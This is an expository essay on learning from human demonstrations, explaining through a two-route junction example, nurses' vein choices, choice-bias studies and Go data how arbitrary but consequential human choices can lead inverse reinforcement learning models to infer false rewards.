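# When human demonstrations do not show which choices matter

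## Arbitrary choices with delayed consequences

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system on records of what people did, instead of writing down what the system should achieve. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify, such as driving across a city or cleaning a table. However, the records don't show which choices matter, and this has little to do with the skill of the people recorded. A competent person often chooses without a reason between options that look equally good to her. Sometimes the options really are equally good, but sometimes they lead to very different results months or years later, and the record of her choice looks the same in both cases.

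A nurse drawing blood can usually use either arm, and for most patients the choice has no later effect. But it can matter for a patient whose kidneys may fail, because that patient may one day need haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Doctors generally prefer to connect the machine through a fistula, a vein that a surgeon has joined to an artery. Surgeons tend to choose the arm the patient does not write with, so that the writing arm stays free during treatment. Doctors widely believe that needles scar and narrow veins, and a scarred vein may not make a usable fistula. Aitken, Anijeet and colleagues (2025), in *UK Kidney Association Clinical Practice Guideline on vascular access for haemodialysis*, therefore suggest keeping needles out of the non-dominant arm above the wrist, where possible, in adults with a high lifetime risk of kidney failure, and out of both arms in children.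 They give the suggestion their lowest grade of evidence and acknowledge that there is little good data on the size of the risk. *Ten tips for the management of vascular access in hemodialysis patients* gives the same advice under the heading "Save the vein".

Skilled staff do not always know any of this. Bouattar, Bezzaz and colleagues (2012), in *La préservation du capital vasculaire au CHU Ibn Sina de Rabat-Maroc*, surveyed nurses at a Moroccan teaching hospital, on wards whose patients had kidney disease or illnesses that can lead to it. The 66 nurses who replied had about nineteen years' experience on average, and 37% of them had no information about preserving veins. They reported puncturing the right arm in 92.3% of cases and the left in 81.5%, so most must have used both. The uninformed 37% were probably not considering a future operation when they chose a vein, though a questionnaire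 cannot show what they were thinking at the time.

Now suppose someone films these nurses to train a machine. The film shows an arm, a needle and a full tube. If a surgeon fails to find a good vein six years later, the failure is recorded in another clinic's files, not in the film.

### Situations, rewards and long-run value

The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms for robots, but they apply equally well to a nurse or a driver. At each step, a person is in some *situation* (textbooks say "state") and takes an *action*. The action and chance together determine the next situation. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driver's policy might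 be to turn left at a certain junction every time, or only half the time. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person, the *demonstrator*, took in them.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each step for how good that step is. The usual assumption is that the person pursues the sum of these numbers over time, so a sensible choice depends on more than the next number. What she needs to compare is the *long-run value* of each action, also known as its Q-value: the total future reward she can expect after taking that action in that situation. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, a situation can bring little reward in itself and still have a high value, because it usually leads to better ones, and the reverse can happen too. In symbols:

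Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and r(s, a) is the reward for that step. The next situation is s′, V(s′) is the total reward she can expect from there onwards, and E is an average over the situations that might follow. V(s′) includes the next reward plus the value of the situation after that, and so on, so a loss ten steps away counts against an action now.

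The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1, a reward counts in full whenever it arrives. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of its full value. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Discounting differs from having a short *planning horizon*, though the two are easy to confuse. A person who discounts considers the distant future but gives it less weight, while a person with a horizon of two steps gives the third step no weight because she has not considered it. *Agent Design Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, defines the planning horizon as how far ahead in time the agent plans. Its example is a dog, which will run to its owner for a reward that is moments away but plausibly does nothing for a goal a few months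 off. The owner, by contrast, may work hard all year for a holiday.

Engineers can use demonstrations to copy behaviour or to infer its purpose. *Imitation learning* trains a system to act as the demonstrator acts. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, fits a model to recorded pairs of situations and actions so that it can predict the action from the situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for the reward function that explains the behaviour, and the system can then learn its own way to earn that reward. (Some authors count IRL as a kind of imitation learning.) *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts how an expert solves a task with why the expert behaves that way. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly, given some routes that an expert drove. Behavioural cloning might learn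 to turn right at a particular intersection. IRL might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful at intersections the expert never visited.

Whichever aim the engineers have, demonstrations give them little information. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, a car reaches a crossroads and the system receives only the fact that the expert turned right. It does not receive the expert's probabilities, such as an 80% chance of turning right and 20% of turning left, the rewards the expert had in mind, or how far ahead the expert looked.

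### The two-route example

Suppose a demonstrator comes to a junction and can go left or right. Neither turn brings an immediate reward, and each of the next two steps brings a reward of 1 on both routes. The final step brings 0 on the left route and −10 on the right.

| Route | At the junction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total over the part she considers | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
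| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 2 | −8 |

The demonstrator adds up carefully but looks only two steps past the junction. Both routes total 2 within that span, so she picks each half the time, although their long-run values are 2 and −8.

Her pick is an *arbitrary choice*, meaning that she has no reason to prefer that option to another she considers equally good. It is also a *consequential choice*, meaning that the options differ in long-run value, whether or not she knows it. A choice can be both because "arbitrary" describes her reasons and "consequential" describes the routes.

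The tie depends on a hard cutoff in the driver's planning horizon, and discounting future rewards is not enough to produce it. The totals in the table use γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, left is worth 1.71 and right −5.58. Even at γ = 0.1, left is worth 0.11 and right 0.10, so a driver who always took the better option would still go left every time. The difference disappears only at γ = 0, when the driver also ignores the two pleasant steps.

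The example assumes the even split, since a tie does not determine how often she goes each way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, notes that a person who maximises long-run value generally has one best action in each situation and always takes it. Real people vary, so a model of them has to explain the variation. Economists usually suppose that the person responds to something the observer cannot see, such as a bruise on the left arm that the nurse notices but the film does not show. The other possibility is an exact tie for the highest value, in which case any mixture of the tied actions does equally well, including always left, always right and a coin toss. Habit or the angle of the road may fix the proportions.

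### Whether people agree and whether it matters

It follows that how regularly people choose and how much depends on the choice are separate matters. Everyday life supplies examples of every combination.

| | The choice matters in the long run | The choice does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **People choose consistently** | Which side of the road to drive on | Which side of the plate to put the fork |
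| **People choose variably** | Which arm to draw blood from, in a patient whose kidneys may fail | Which of two identical cartons of milk to take from the shelf |

How consistently people make a choice does not show whether it matters. Drivers in any one country keep to the same side of the road, and those who do not will soon collide with others. Hosts who lay a formal table are about as consistent in where they put the forks, although the meal would go just as well with the forks on the right, even if a guest might disapprove. Shoppers take either of two similar cartons, and it makes no difference. Nurses also use either of a patient's arms unless they have been told otherwise, but for some patients the choice may matter later.

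With enough records, a learner that has only demonstrations can tell which row a choice belongs to by counting how often people go each way, but it does not observe the column. The two-route junction is in the lower left cell. Changing the −10 to 0 would move it to the lower right, but the demonstrator would behave the same way, because that number lies beyond the part of the road she considers.

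The rows also do not show which choices were arbitrary and which were reasoned. A consistent choice can come from knowledge, habit or an arbitrary convention. A nurse who always stands at the patient's right may always use the right arm without thinking about it, while one who switches between arms may have a good medical reason each time.

A choice can also change rows depending on who makes it. Surgeons often want the cephalic vein, a vein of the arm, for a fistula, so doctors are supposed to avoid puncturing it in patients with advanced kidney disease. In *Attitudes and practices of Chinese physicians regarding chronic kidney disease*, a survey of hospital doctors, nearly 80% of kidney specialists reported following this rule, but more than half of the other doctors did not follow it. A film of the specialists would show a nearly consistent practice and a film of the whole hospital would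 show a mixture, even though the vein matters equally to the patient in both.

### Indifference, a short horizon or ignorance

At least three different reasons could lead a demonstrator to go left half the time and right half the time, and the records would be identical in each case.

She may really be indifferent. The third step may bring 0 on both routes, or it may bring something on the right that other people would hate but she does not mind. In either case, both routes have a long-run value of 2 for her. Even if she looked as far ahead as possible and knew everything about the routes, she would have no reason to prefer either. A nurse is in the same position with a patient who has no prospect of kidney disease.

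She may have a short planning horizon, as in the example. She would mind the −10 very much, and she might correctly say where the right-hand road ends if someone asked. The loss doesn't affect her decision because she stops planning one step before it. A nurse on a busy ward is in the same position when she once learned about fistulas but is now thinking about getting the sample.

Or she may not know how the world works. She looks three steps ahead, or thirty, but with a wrong or incomplete map. If she believes that both roads end harmlessly, she values each at 2. If she knows that one road ends badly but not which one, each has an even chance of the −10, so she values each at 2 − 5 = −3. She dreads the bad outcome but still has no basis for choosing between the roads. The uninformed nurses in Rabat resemble the driver with the wrong map. Even the specialists know less than they would like,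 given what Aitken and colleagues say about the data.

The three demonstrators would respond differently if someone at the junction told them what lies at the end of the right-hand road. The ignorant one would go left from then on. The short-sighted one would also go left, at least while the warning was fresh. The indifferent one would keep choosing as before. By their own standards, half of the ignorant and short-sighted demonstrators' journeys are mistakes, and none of the indifferent one's are.

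Rawat and Rust treat a policy as the result of a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about which situations follow which actions. Different combinations of these can produce the same policy. Indifference is part of the reward function, and ignorance is part of the beliefs. A planning horizon does not exactly match any of the three. The discount factor is the closest, but as the arithmetic above shows, discounting lowers the weight of the −10, but not to zero.

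The overlap also occurs outside ties. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who walks to a vegetarian café by a long route instead of a shorter one past a doughnut shop. She may have avoided the doughnut shop because she knew she would give in to temptation. She may have set out for a noodle shop, unaware that it had closed, and settled for the café. Or she may just like a long walk. Her route could therefore reflect how she plans, a false belief or a simple preference. Temptation is a different planning weakness from a short horizon, but it is hard to identify from behaviour for the same reason.

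Ignorance, unlike indifference, can decrease with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries many film genres before finding that she enjoys thrillers most. Unlike the driver, who doesn't know the road, she doesn't at first know her own rewards. In the paper's model, she sees the reward after each action and improves over time. This is realistic for films, since she knows within a couple of hours whether she enjoyed one.

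Delay makes such learning harder. The driver on the right-hand road gets the −10 three steps after the turn, with two good steps in between, and has to work out which of her earlier actions caused it. Gammelli and colleagues call this the problem of credit assignment and give the example of chess, where a player learns the outcome only when the game ends. The driver at least suffers the loss herself, but a nurse who punctures the wrong vein may never hear of the damage, because a surgeon in a different department finds the scar years later.

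## Why competent people pick arbitrarily

Poor feedback explains some arbitrary choices, but people also make them sensibly, because comparing options takes time. In an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a shopper faces a row of identical soup cans. She has no reason to take any particular can, and she would be foolish to look for one. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), which Ullmann-Margalit wrote with Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes this behaviour from ordinary choosing. People *choose* when their act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*). They *pick* when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit considered picking pervasive, and thought that life in a commercial society would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose instead.

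Something must still cause the shopper to take one can. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that when reasons fail to single out an option, a person has to fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. This process isn't necessarily as random as a coin toss.

### Indifference and indecision

People also get stuck between options that they do not consider equal. A driver choosing between a coastal road home and a road that is ten minutes faster might be unable to decide how much time the view is worth. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) uses the term "Hard Cases" for choices like this, in which every option has reasons in its favour but weighing those reasons does not settle which to choose.

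Economists call the driver's condition *indecisiveness*, and it makes preferences harder to infer from behaviour. If a person can rank every pair of options, then choosing x over y shows that she likes x at least as much as y. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that this inference is less simple if she cannot rank some pairs. The undecided driver still has to take some road home, so the choice of road may not reveal a preference.

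A small improvement to one option can help to show whether someone is indifferent or torn. Suppose the council resurfaces a short stretch of the coast road. A driver who had rated the roads exactly equal should now take the coast road every time, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. A driver who was torn between the view and the ten minutes will probably stay torn, since slightly smoother tarmac does not help her decide what the view is worth. If a driver noticed and liked the improvement but still sometimes takes the other road, she was not indifferent. If she now always takes the coast road, she may have been indifferent, or she may have been torn and the improvement was just enough to decide it.

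Eliaz and Ok (*Indifference or indecisiveness?*, 2006) showed that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness using only a person's choices. They started from a standard consistency rule in economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if a person would take A when B is also on offer, she must also be willing to take A whenever it is available and she would take B. The undecided driver breaks this rule. If A is the old coast road, B the fast road and A+ the resurfaced coast road, she might take either A or B when only those two are on offer. Given all three, she might take A+ or B but never A, because A+ is the same road with a better surface. She now accepts B while refusing A, although she accepted both before. An indifferent driver would take only A+. Eliaz and Ok showed that a workable theory of choice could rest on a weaker version of the axiom.

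Such tests need more information than a video of someone working provides. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, let 282 subjects select more than one gift-card bundle from a menu, and compared a version of the task that required a choice with one that did not. A driver can take only one road at a time, so her demonstration contains a single action whether she was certain, indifferent or torn.

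Even a perfect test for indifference would detect only ties in a person's own reckoning, and would miss any loss she had left out of it. The two-route junction shows this. The driver there looks two steps ahead, and both routes total 2 within that span. If the first step of the right-hand route earns an extra 0.1, she compares 2.1 with 2 and goes right every time, so the test finds no indifference. However, the true totals are −7.9 on the right and 2 on the left. She averaged −3 when she went each way half the time, and now she gets −7.9 on every journey.

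### Picks that follow a pattern

People choosing between equal options can favour one because of its position. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People strongly favoured the pairs on the right. Nisbett and Wilson put the preference for the right-most pair over the left-most at almost four to one. The percentages they published a year later give a ratio of a little over three to one, as reproduced in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani.

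Nakajima and colleagues looked for the same effect in everyday life in Japan. They photographed three adjacent bins of disposable chopsticks in a university cafeteria over five days, and 13 students estimated from the photographs how many pairs were left. By these estimates, diners took an average of 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. The researchers also counted the gaps on supermarket shelves where identical products stood in several rows. Shoppers again took more from the right, though by a smaller margin.

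They think people prefer one side mainly because most people are right-handed. An earlier experiment by Nakajima and other colleagues supports this. Participants in a mock shop each wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, supposedly for monitoring. Its real purpose, which they didn't realise, was to make them reach with a particular hand. Those who reached with the left hand preferred the opposite side from those who reached with the right.

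| Identical items in four positions | Far left | Centre left | Centre right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings, passers-by | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| Japanese supermarkets | 21% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Mock shop, right hand | 8% | 8% | 22% | 62% |
| Mock shop, left hand | 63% | 17% | 13% | 7% |

The pattern also depends on the place. In a Californian study that Nakajima and colleagues tried to replicate, supermarket shoppers took 52% of items from the middle of three rows, where an even split would give 33%. Another team reproduced the right-side preference with athletic socks, but only when people were short of time. An attempt to repeat the stockings study had mixed results. So when people pick between identical things, their choices often favour one position, but it is hard to predict which.

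Whether the hand effect expresses a preference is debatable. A right-handed shopper may save a little effort by taking the nearest item, and that could count as a reason. But the reason is ease of reach, so a system that inferred that she valued the scissors on the right more than identical scissors on the left would be wrong.

### Sincere explanations

Nisbett and Wilson asked the passers-by why they had preferred their pair, and nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

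The account of the stockings study does not list the reasons people gave instead, but another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggests what they might have been like. They had 81 psychology students memorise word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. These reasons may have been true, but they do not explain why learning the word pairs made the intended answers twice as common.

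People who solve a problem well can be wrong about how they solved it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically saw within 45 seconds that they could make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had established was no help. Everyone who saw both hints said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

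Some philosophers think these results have been given too much weight. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that they do not show that people are poor judges of their own decision-making, because critics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a passer-by might accurately report that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed finer, without knowing that its position made it seem so. The distinction is fair, and it defends her honesty and perhaps her self-knowledge. But an observer still cannot tell from her report whether the stockings differed, because she would say the same thing if the last pair really had been finer.

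The passers-by also complicate the distinction between picking and choosing. They were asked for the best pair and apparently believed they had found it, so they thought they were choosing, though an observer who knew the stockings were identical would say they were picking.

### Habits and conventions

Habit can make an arbitrary choice even more regular. A nurse who always stands on the patient's right, and so always uses the right arm, might have used the left just as readily if her first ward had kept the trolley on the other side.

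Conventions can have the same effect on a whole population. A driver in Japan keeps left because everyone else does, and she would keep right in France for the same reason. She need not think left is better. Because she has a reason to keep left, she is choosing in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, even if the country could just as well have settled on the right. A million recorded journeys would therefore show near-perfect agreement without showing that people prefer the left.

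### How far practised players look ahead

Choosing the right-hand stockings leaves nobody worse off later, because the stockings do not differ. Skilled people also pick arbitrarily between options that do differ, and how far ahead they look helps explain why. Board games are useful for studying this because researchers can record every move and work out what would have followed from the moves not played.

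van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a relative of noughts and crosses in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model gives each position a rough score based on patterns of pieces, explores promising continuations and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play that the model finds, counting both players' moves.

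Thirty people played against the computer in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move from the first session to the last. They gained about 90 points of Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, depth increased by a little under one move between the first 20 games and the last 20.

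The best-fitting depth was between four and six moves, higher than what the players themselves reported and what earlier studies had found. The researchers explain that the model plans its first few moves concretely and later ones only loosely, and that it often keeps searching after its decision is effectively settled. When they gave it a more realistic rule for stopping, the estimates fell but still increased with practice, so the evidence that practice deepens planning is stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. The model predicted about 41% of the moves that players made in a separate test against other people, which is far above chance but well short of a full account of their thinking.

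Even practised players can plan less deeply when they are rushed. In a further experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, and their estimated planning depth was lower when they had less time. However, they did not play measurably better with more time, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns when they had longer.

People seem to plan very little when they play a game for the first time. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played each other at unfamiliar board games, each playing any given game only once. A model that looked only one step ahead predicted their 9,892 moves better than a model that searched about five steps ahead and better than random play. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper versions did about as well. The two studies used different games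 and models, so the difference between their planning depths does not measure the effect of experience.

The models in both studies represent limited foresight more realistically than the hard cutoff in the two-route example. A player judges the last position she imagines by how promising it looks, rather than treating everything beyond it as worth nothing. Two moves can therefore seem equal to her when they lead to positions that look equally good, even if one position is lost against a strong opponent. Experience can help her look further ahead, and in some games it can also teach her to recognise danger earlier, but it does not remove the limit on her foresight in any game too large for her to work out completely.

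### What Go professionals overlooked

Go is much more complex than four-in-a-row, and professionals have studied it for centuries, so it offers a good test of whether an entire community of experts can miss differences between options. The test is possible because computer programs now judge moves better than the experts can. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

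In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used another such program, KataGo, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo found its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The score was 100 minus the difference between the two estimates, so a move three percentage points worse than KataGo's choice scored 97.

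The quality of professional play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the Go program AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and strong programs became available to players. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in their earlier records. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so the gap almost closed.

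Players did more than memorise the program's answers. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves also improved. Moves after the twentieth improved too, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that the programs caused the improvement, which timing alone would not prove. Korean players doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

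Together, these findings show that professionals had long been passing over better moves, and that many of them could play better once they could learn from a program. Shin and colleagues also noticed that the quality of the first ten moves rose and fell slightly during the 1980s. They suggest, though this is speculation, that players may have discovered better openings and then abandoned them because they could not fully appreciate their value.

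However, the data include only the moves and KataGo's estimates, not how players ranked their alternatives, so they cannot show that players regarded the better and worse moves as equal. A professional who played a move three points below the best may have chosen arbitrarily because she thought the two were equally good. But she may also have been sure hers was better, or never have considered the other, and then her choice was not arbitrary. The scores compare her move with the one KataGo rated highest, which may not have been among the moves she was choosing between. They also assume very strong play on both sides, so a small difference might matter less in a game between two people.

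*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* cites move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol as an example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, which suggests that they had not expected it, not that they had rated it equal to the usual moves. The example therefore doesn't show that experts choose arbitrarily among moves they consider equal. A direct test would ask professionals which moves in a position they consider equally good, then have a program score those moves. If the scores differed widely, the players would have been making arbitrary choices that mattered.

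Without such a test, a professional's arbitrary choices are hard to find even in a complete record of her games. If she considers two openings equally good, she may alternate between them, or she may spend thirty years playing the one her teacher taught her. If asked why, she could give a sincere reason in either case, as the passers-by could for choosing one of four identical pairs of stockings.

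## What one arbitrary choice tells an observer

How much an observer can learn from an arbitrary choice depends on what the observer assumes about the person making it. Suppose an observer uses the driver's journeys through the two-route junction, where she goes each way half the time, to work out how good each road is for her. If the observer assumes that she looks only two steps ahead, the observer learns nothing about the bad end of the right-hand road, but under either of two more common assumptions, the journeys seem to prove that the road has no bad end.

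### When a choice carries no information

Let z be the reward on the final step of the right-hand route. Its true value is −10. To keep the sums short, suppose the observer knows every reward except z.

An action carries no information about a feature of the reward function if it is equally probable whatever the feature's value. The driver who looks only two steps past the junction turns right half the time whatever z is, so her right turn carries no information about z.

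Bayes' rule shows what follows. To compare two possible values of z, the observer multiplies the odds from before the journey by a *likelihood ratio*:

odds after = odds before × P(right | z = −10) / P(right | z = 0)

The vertical bar means "if". For this driver the ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the odds do not change. Watching her again does not help, since each journey multiplies the odds by 1.

A choice that is uninformative about one reward can still be informative about another. If the driver turned right every time, the observer could infer that she preferred something in the first two steps of that road. This might indirectly change the observer's view of z, if the observer already believed that roads with a pleasant start tend to have a pleasant end. The condition therefore has to hold after accounting for any such beliefs about how the rewards are related.

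A choice can also be uninformative without being arbitrary. A driver who knew both roads and always took the better one would go left whether z was −10 or −20. She would have a good reason, and the choice would matter, but an observer could not tell from it how bad the right-hand road was.

### The junction under three assumptions

Suppose the record contains 100 journeys, 50 in each direction, and the observer assumes that the driver always takes the best option. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) states that every action an optimal demonstrator ever takes in a situation has the highest long-run value available there. The left route is worth 2 and the right route 2 + z, so a single right turn implies that z is at least 0, which is false. A single left turn implies that z is at most 0. Together they imply that z is exactly 0 and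 the routes are equally good. Any mix of the two turns would lead to the same conclusion, even one left and 99 right. Later evidence cannot correct it, because the observer has given z = −10 a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Most researchers allow for some mistakes. They assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in long-run value:

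P(left) / P(right) = exp(β × [Q(left) − Q(right)])

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls this the standard model of human decision-making and notes that researchers usually treat β as fixed. Here β is 1, and the observer assumes that the driver takes the whole road into account.

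The observer estimates the difference in value as the logarithm of the odds in the record, ln(50/50) = 0. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The observer can therefore be about 95% confident that the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The true difference is 2 − (−8) = 10, which is fifty standard errors from the estimate. A driver who really chose in this way would favour the left by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. She would rarely turn right even once in 100 journeys, but the record shows 50 right turns.

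Finally, suppose the observer correctly assumes that the driver looks two steps ahead. The probability of any particular sequence of 100 turns is then 0.5¹⁰⁰ for every value of z, so the observer's beliefs about z do not change.

The observer can still learn about the steps she does consider. If she makes Boltzmann-type mistakes within her two-step horizon, the same arithmetic gives a difference of 0 with a standard error of 0.2, which is correct for those two steps. The far-sighted calculation was wrong only because it applied this result to the whole road.

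| What the observer assumes about the driver | What one right turn implies about z | What 50 turns each way imply about z |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes the best option | It is 0 or more | It is exactly 0 |
| She is Boltzmann-rational and far-sighted | 0 is favoured over −10 by about 11,000 to 1 | It is within about 0.4 of 0 |
| She looks two steps ahead | Nothing | Nothing |

### Missing and false information

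The observer who assumes a two-step horizon lacks information about z, while the other two have false information. After 10,000 evenly split journeys, the standard error of the far-sighted Boltzmann estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and after a million, to 0.002. The estimate stays at 0, and the observer becomes more certain of it. The observer who assumes a two-step horizon knows no more about z after a million journeys than before the first.

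Checking the model against the data does not reveal the error. If the two roads really were equally good, a Boltzmann-rational driver would split her journeys evenly, and the record shows an even split.

False information is also harder to correct. Suppose both observers begin with even odds between z = −10 and z = 0, and after the 100 journeys a passenger warns them that the right-hand road ends badly. If such a warning is 100 times as likely when z is −10, the observer who assumed a two-step horizon now favours −10 by 100 to 1. The observer who assumed far-sightedness had already reached odds of about 10¹⁸⁷ to 1 in favour of 0, so the warning makes no practical difference.

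The two observers would also drive differently before the warning. If −10 and 0 are equally likely, the right-hand road has an expected total of 2 − 5 = −3, so the observer with missing information would go left. The other observer would have no reason to avoid the right-hand road.

Assuming a less reliable driver, by lowering β, only delays the false conclusion. At β = 0.02, the estimate is still 0, but its standard error is 0.2/0.02 = 10, so the true value remains plausible. After 10,000 journeys, the standard error is back down to 1. Setting β to 0 would prevent the error, but the observer would then learn nothing from any choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β so that less reliable judgements count for less. Using this at the junction would require knowing that the driver's turns do not reflect the long-run value of the roads.

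*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a declared limit instead of a probability model of the driver. Someone sets an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour, and the observer keeps every reward function consistent with it. Our driver averages −3 when she could have 2, so she loses 5 per journey. With a limit of 5, z could be anything from −10 to 10. With a limit of 1, z would have to lie between −2 and 2, which excludes the true value. The method is therefore safe only if the limit is at least as large as her actual loss, and the observer cannot work out such a limit from her turns at this junction.

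Kim and colleagues also point out that likelihood-based methods tend to assign higher rewards to whatever people do often. This is a problem when arbitrary choices follow a pattern. Fitted to the passers-by's choices among identical stockings, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would assign the far-right pair a reward ln(40/12), or about 1.2, higher than the far-left pair's.

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. But if she noticed only one packet, she would have bought it whatever her taste in packaging, so her purchase carries no information about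 that taste. In the paper's simulations, such mistakes often did not change the robot's later behavior, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known rewards and known weaknesses, then tried to recover the rewards from their behaviour. Treating a person with a systematic weakness as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a distant one lies beyond her horizon. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger, the same mistake as at the junction.

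According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), even a nearly correct model can give very wrong rewards. In the junction example, an observer could predict the driver correctly at every other junction in the city and still be wrong by 10 about this one.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also prove that a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof uses a demonstrator whose behaviour is distorted at exactly the recorded actions, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also show that, under some further conditions, the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter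 bound.

However, one condition of the guarantee is that an observer with a perfect model of the demonstrator could recover her true reward function. No observer could do that for the two-step driver, because she behaves the same way for every value of z. The guarantee therefore does not apply to choices that are both arbitrary and consequential.

### Options that are nearly the same

Boltzmann models can also produce false information when some options are nearly identical. They come from a rule by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability is the exponential of the reward, this rule becomes the Boltzmann model, which computer scientists also call a *softmax*.

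Critics of Luce's rule soon noticed that duplicate options distort its predictions. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, give the example of two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. The rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the one already there, reduces the probability of each path to 0.25. The probability of going left has halved, although the person has gained no real alternative.

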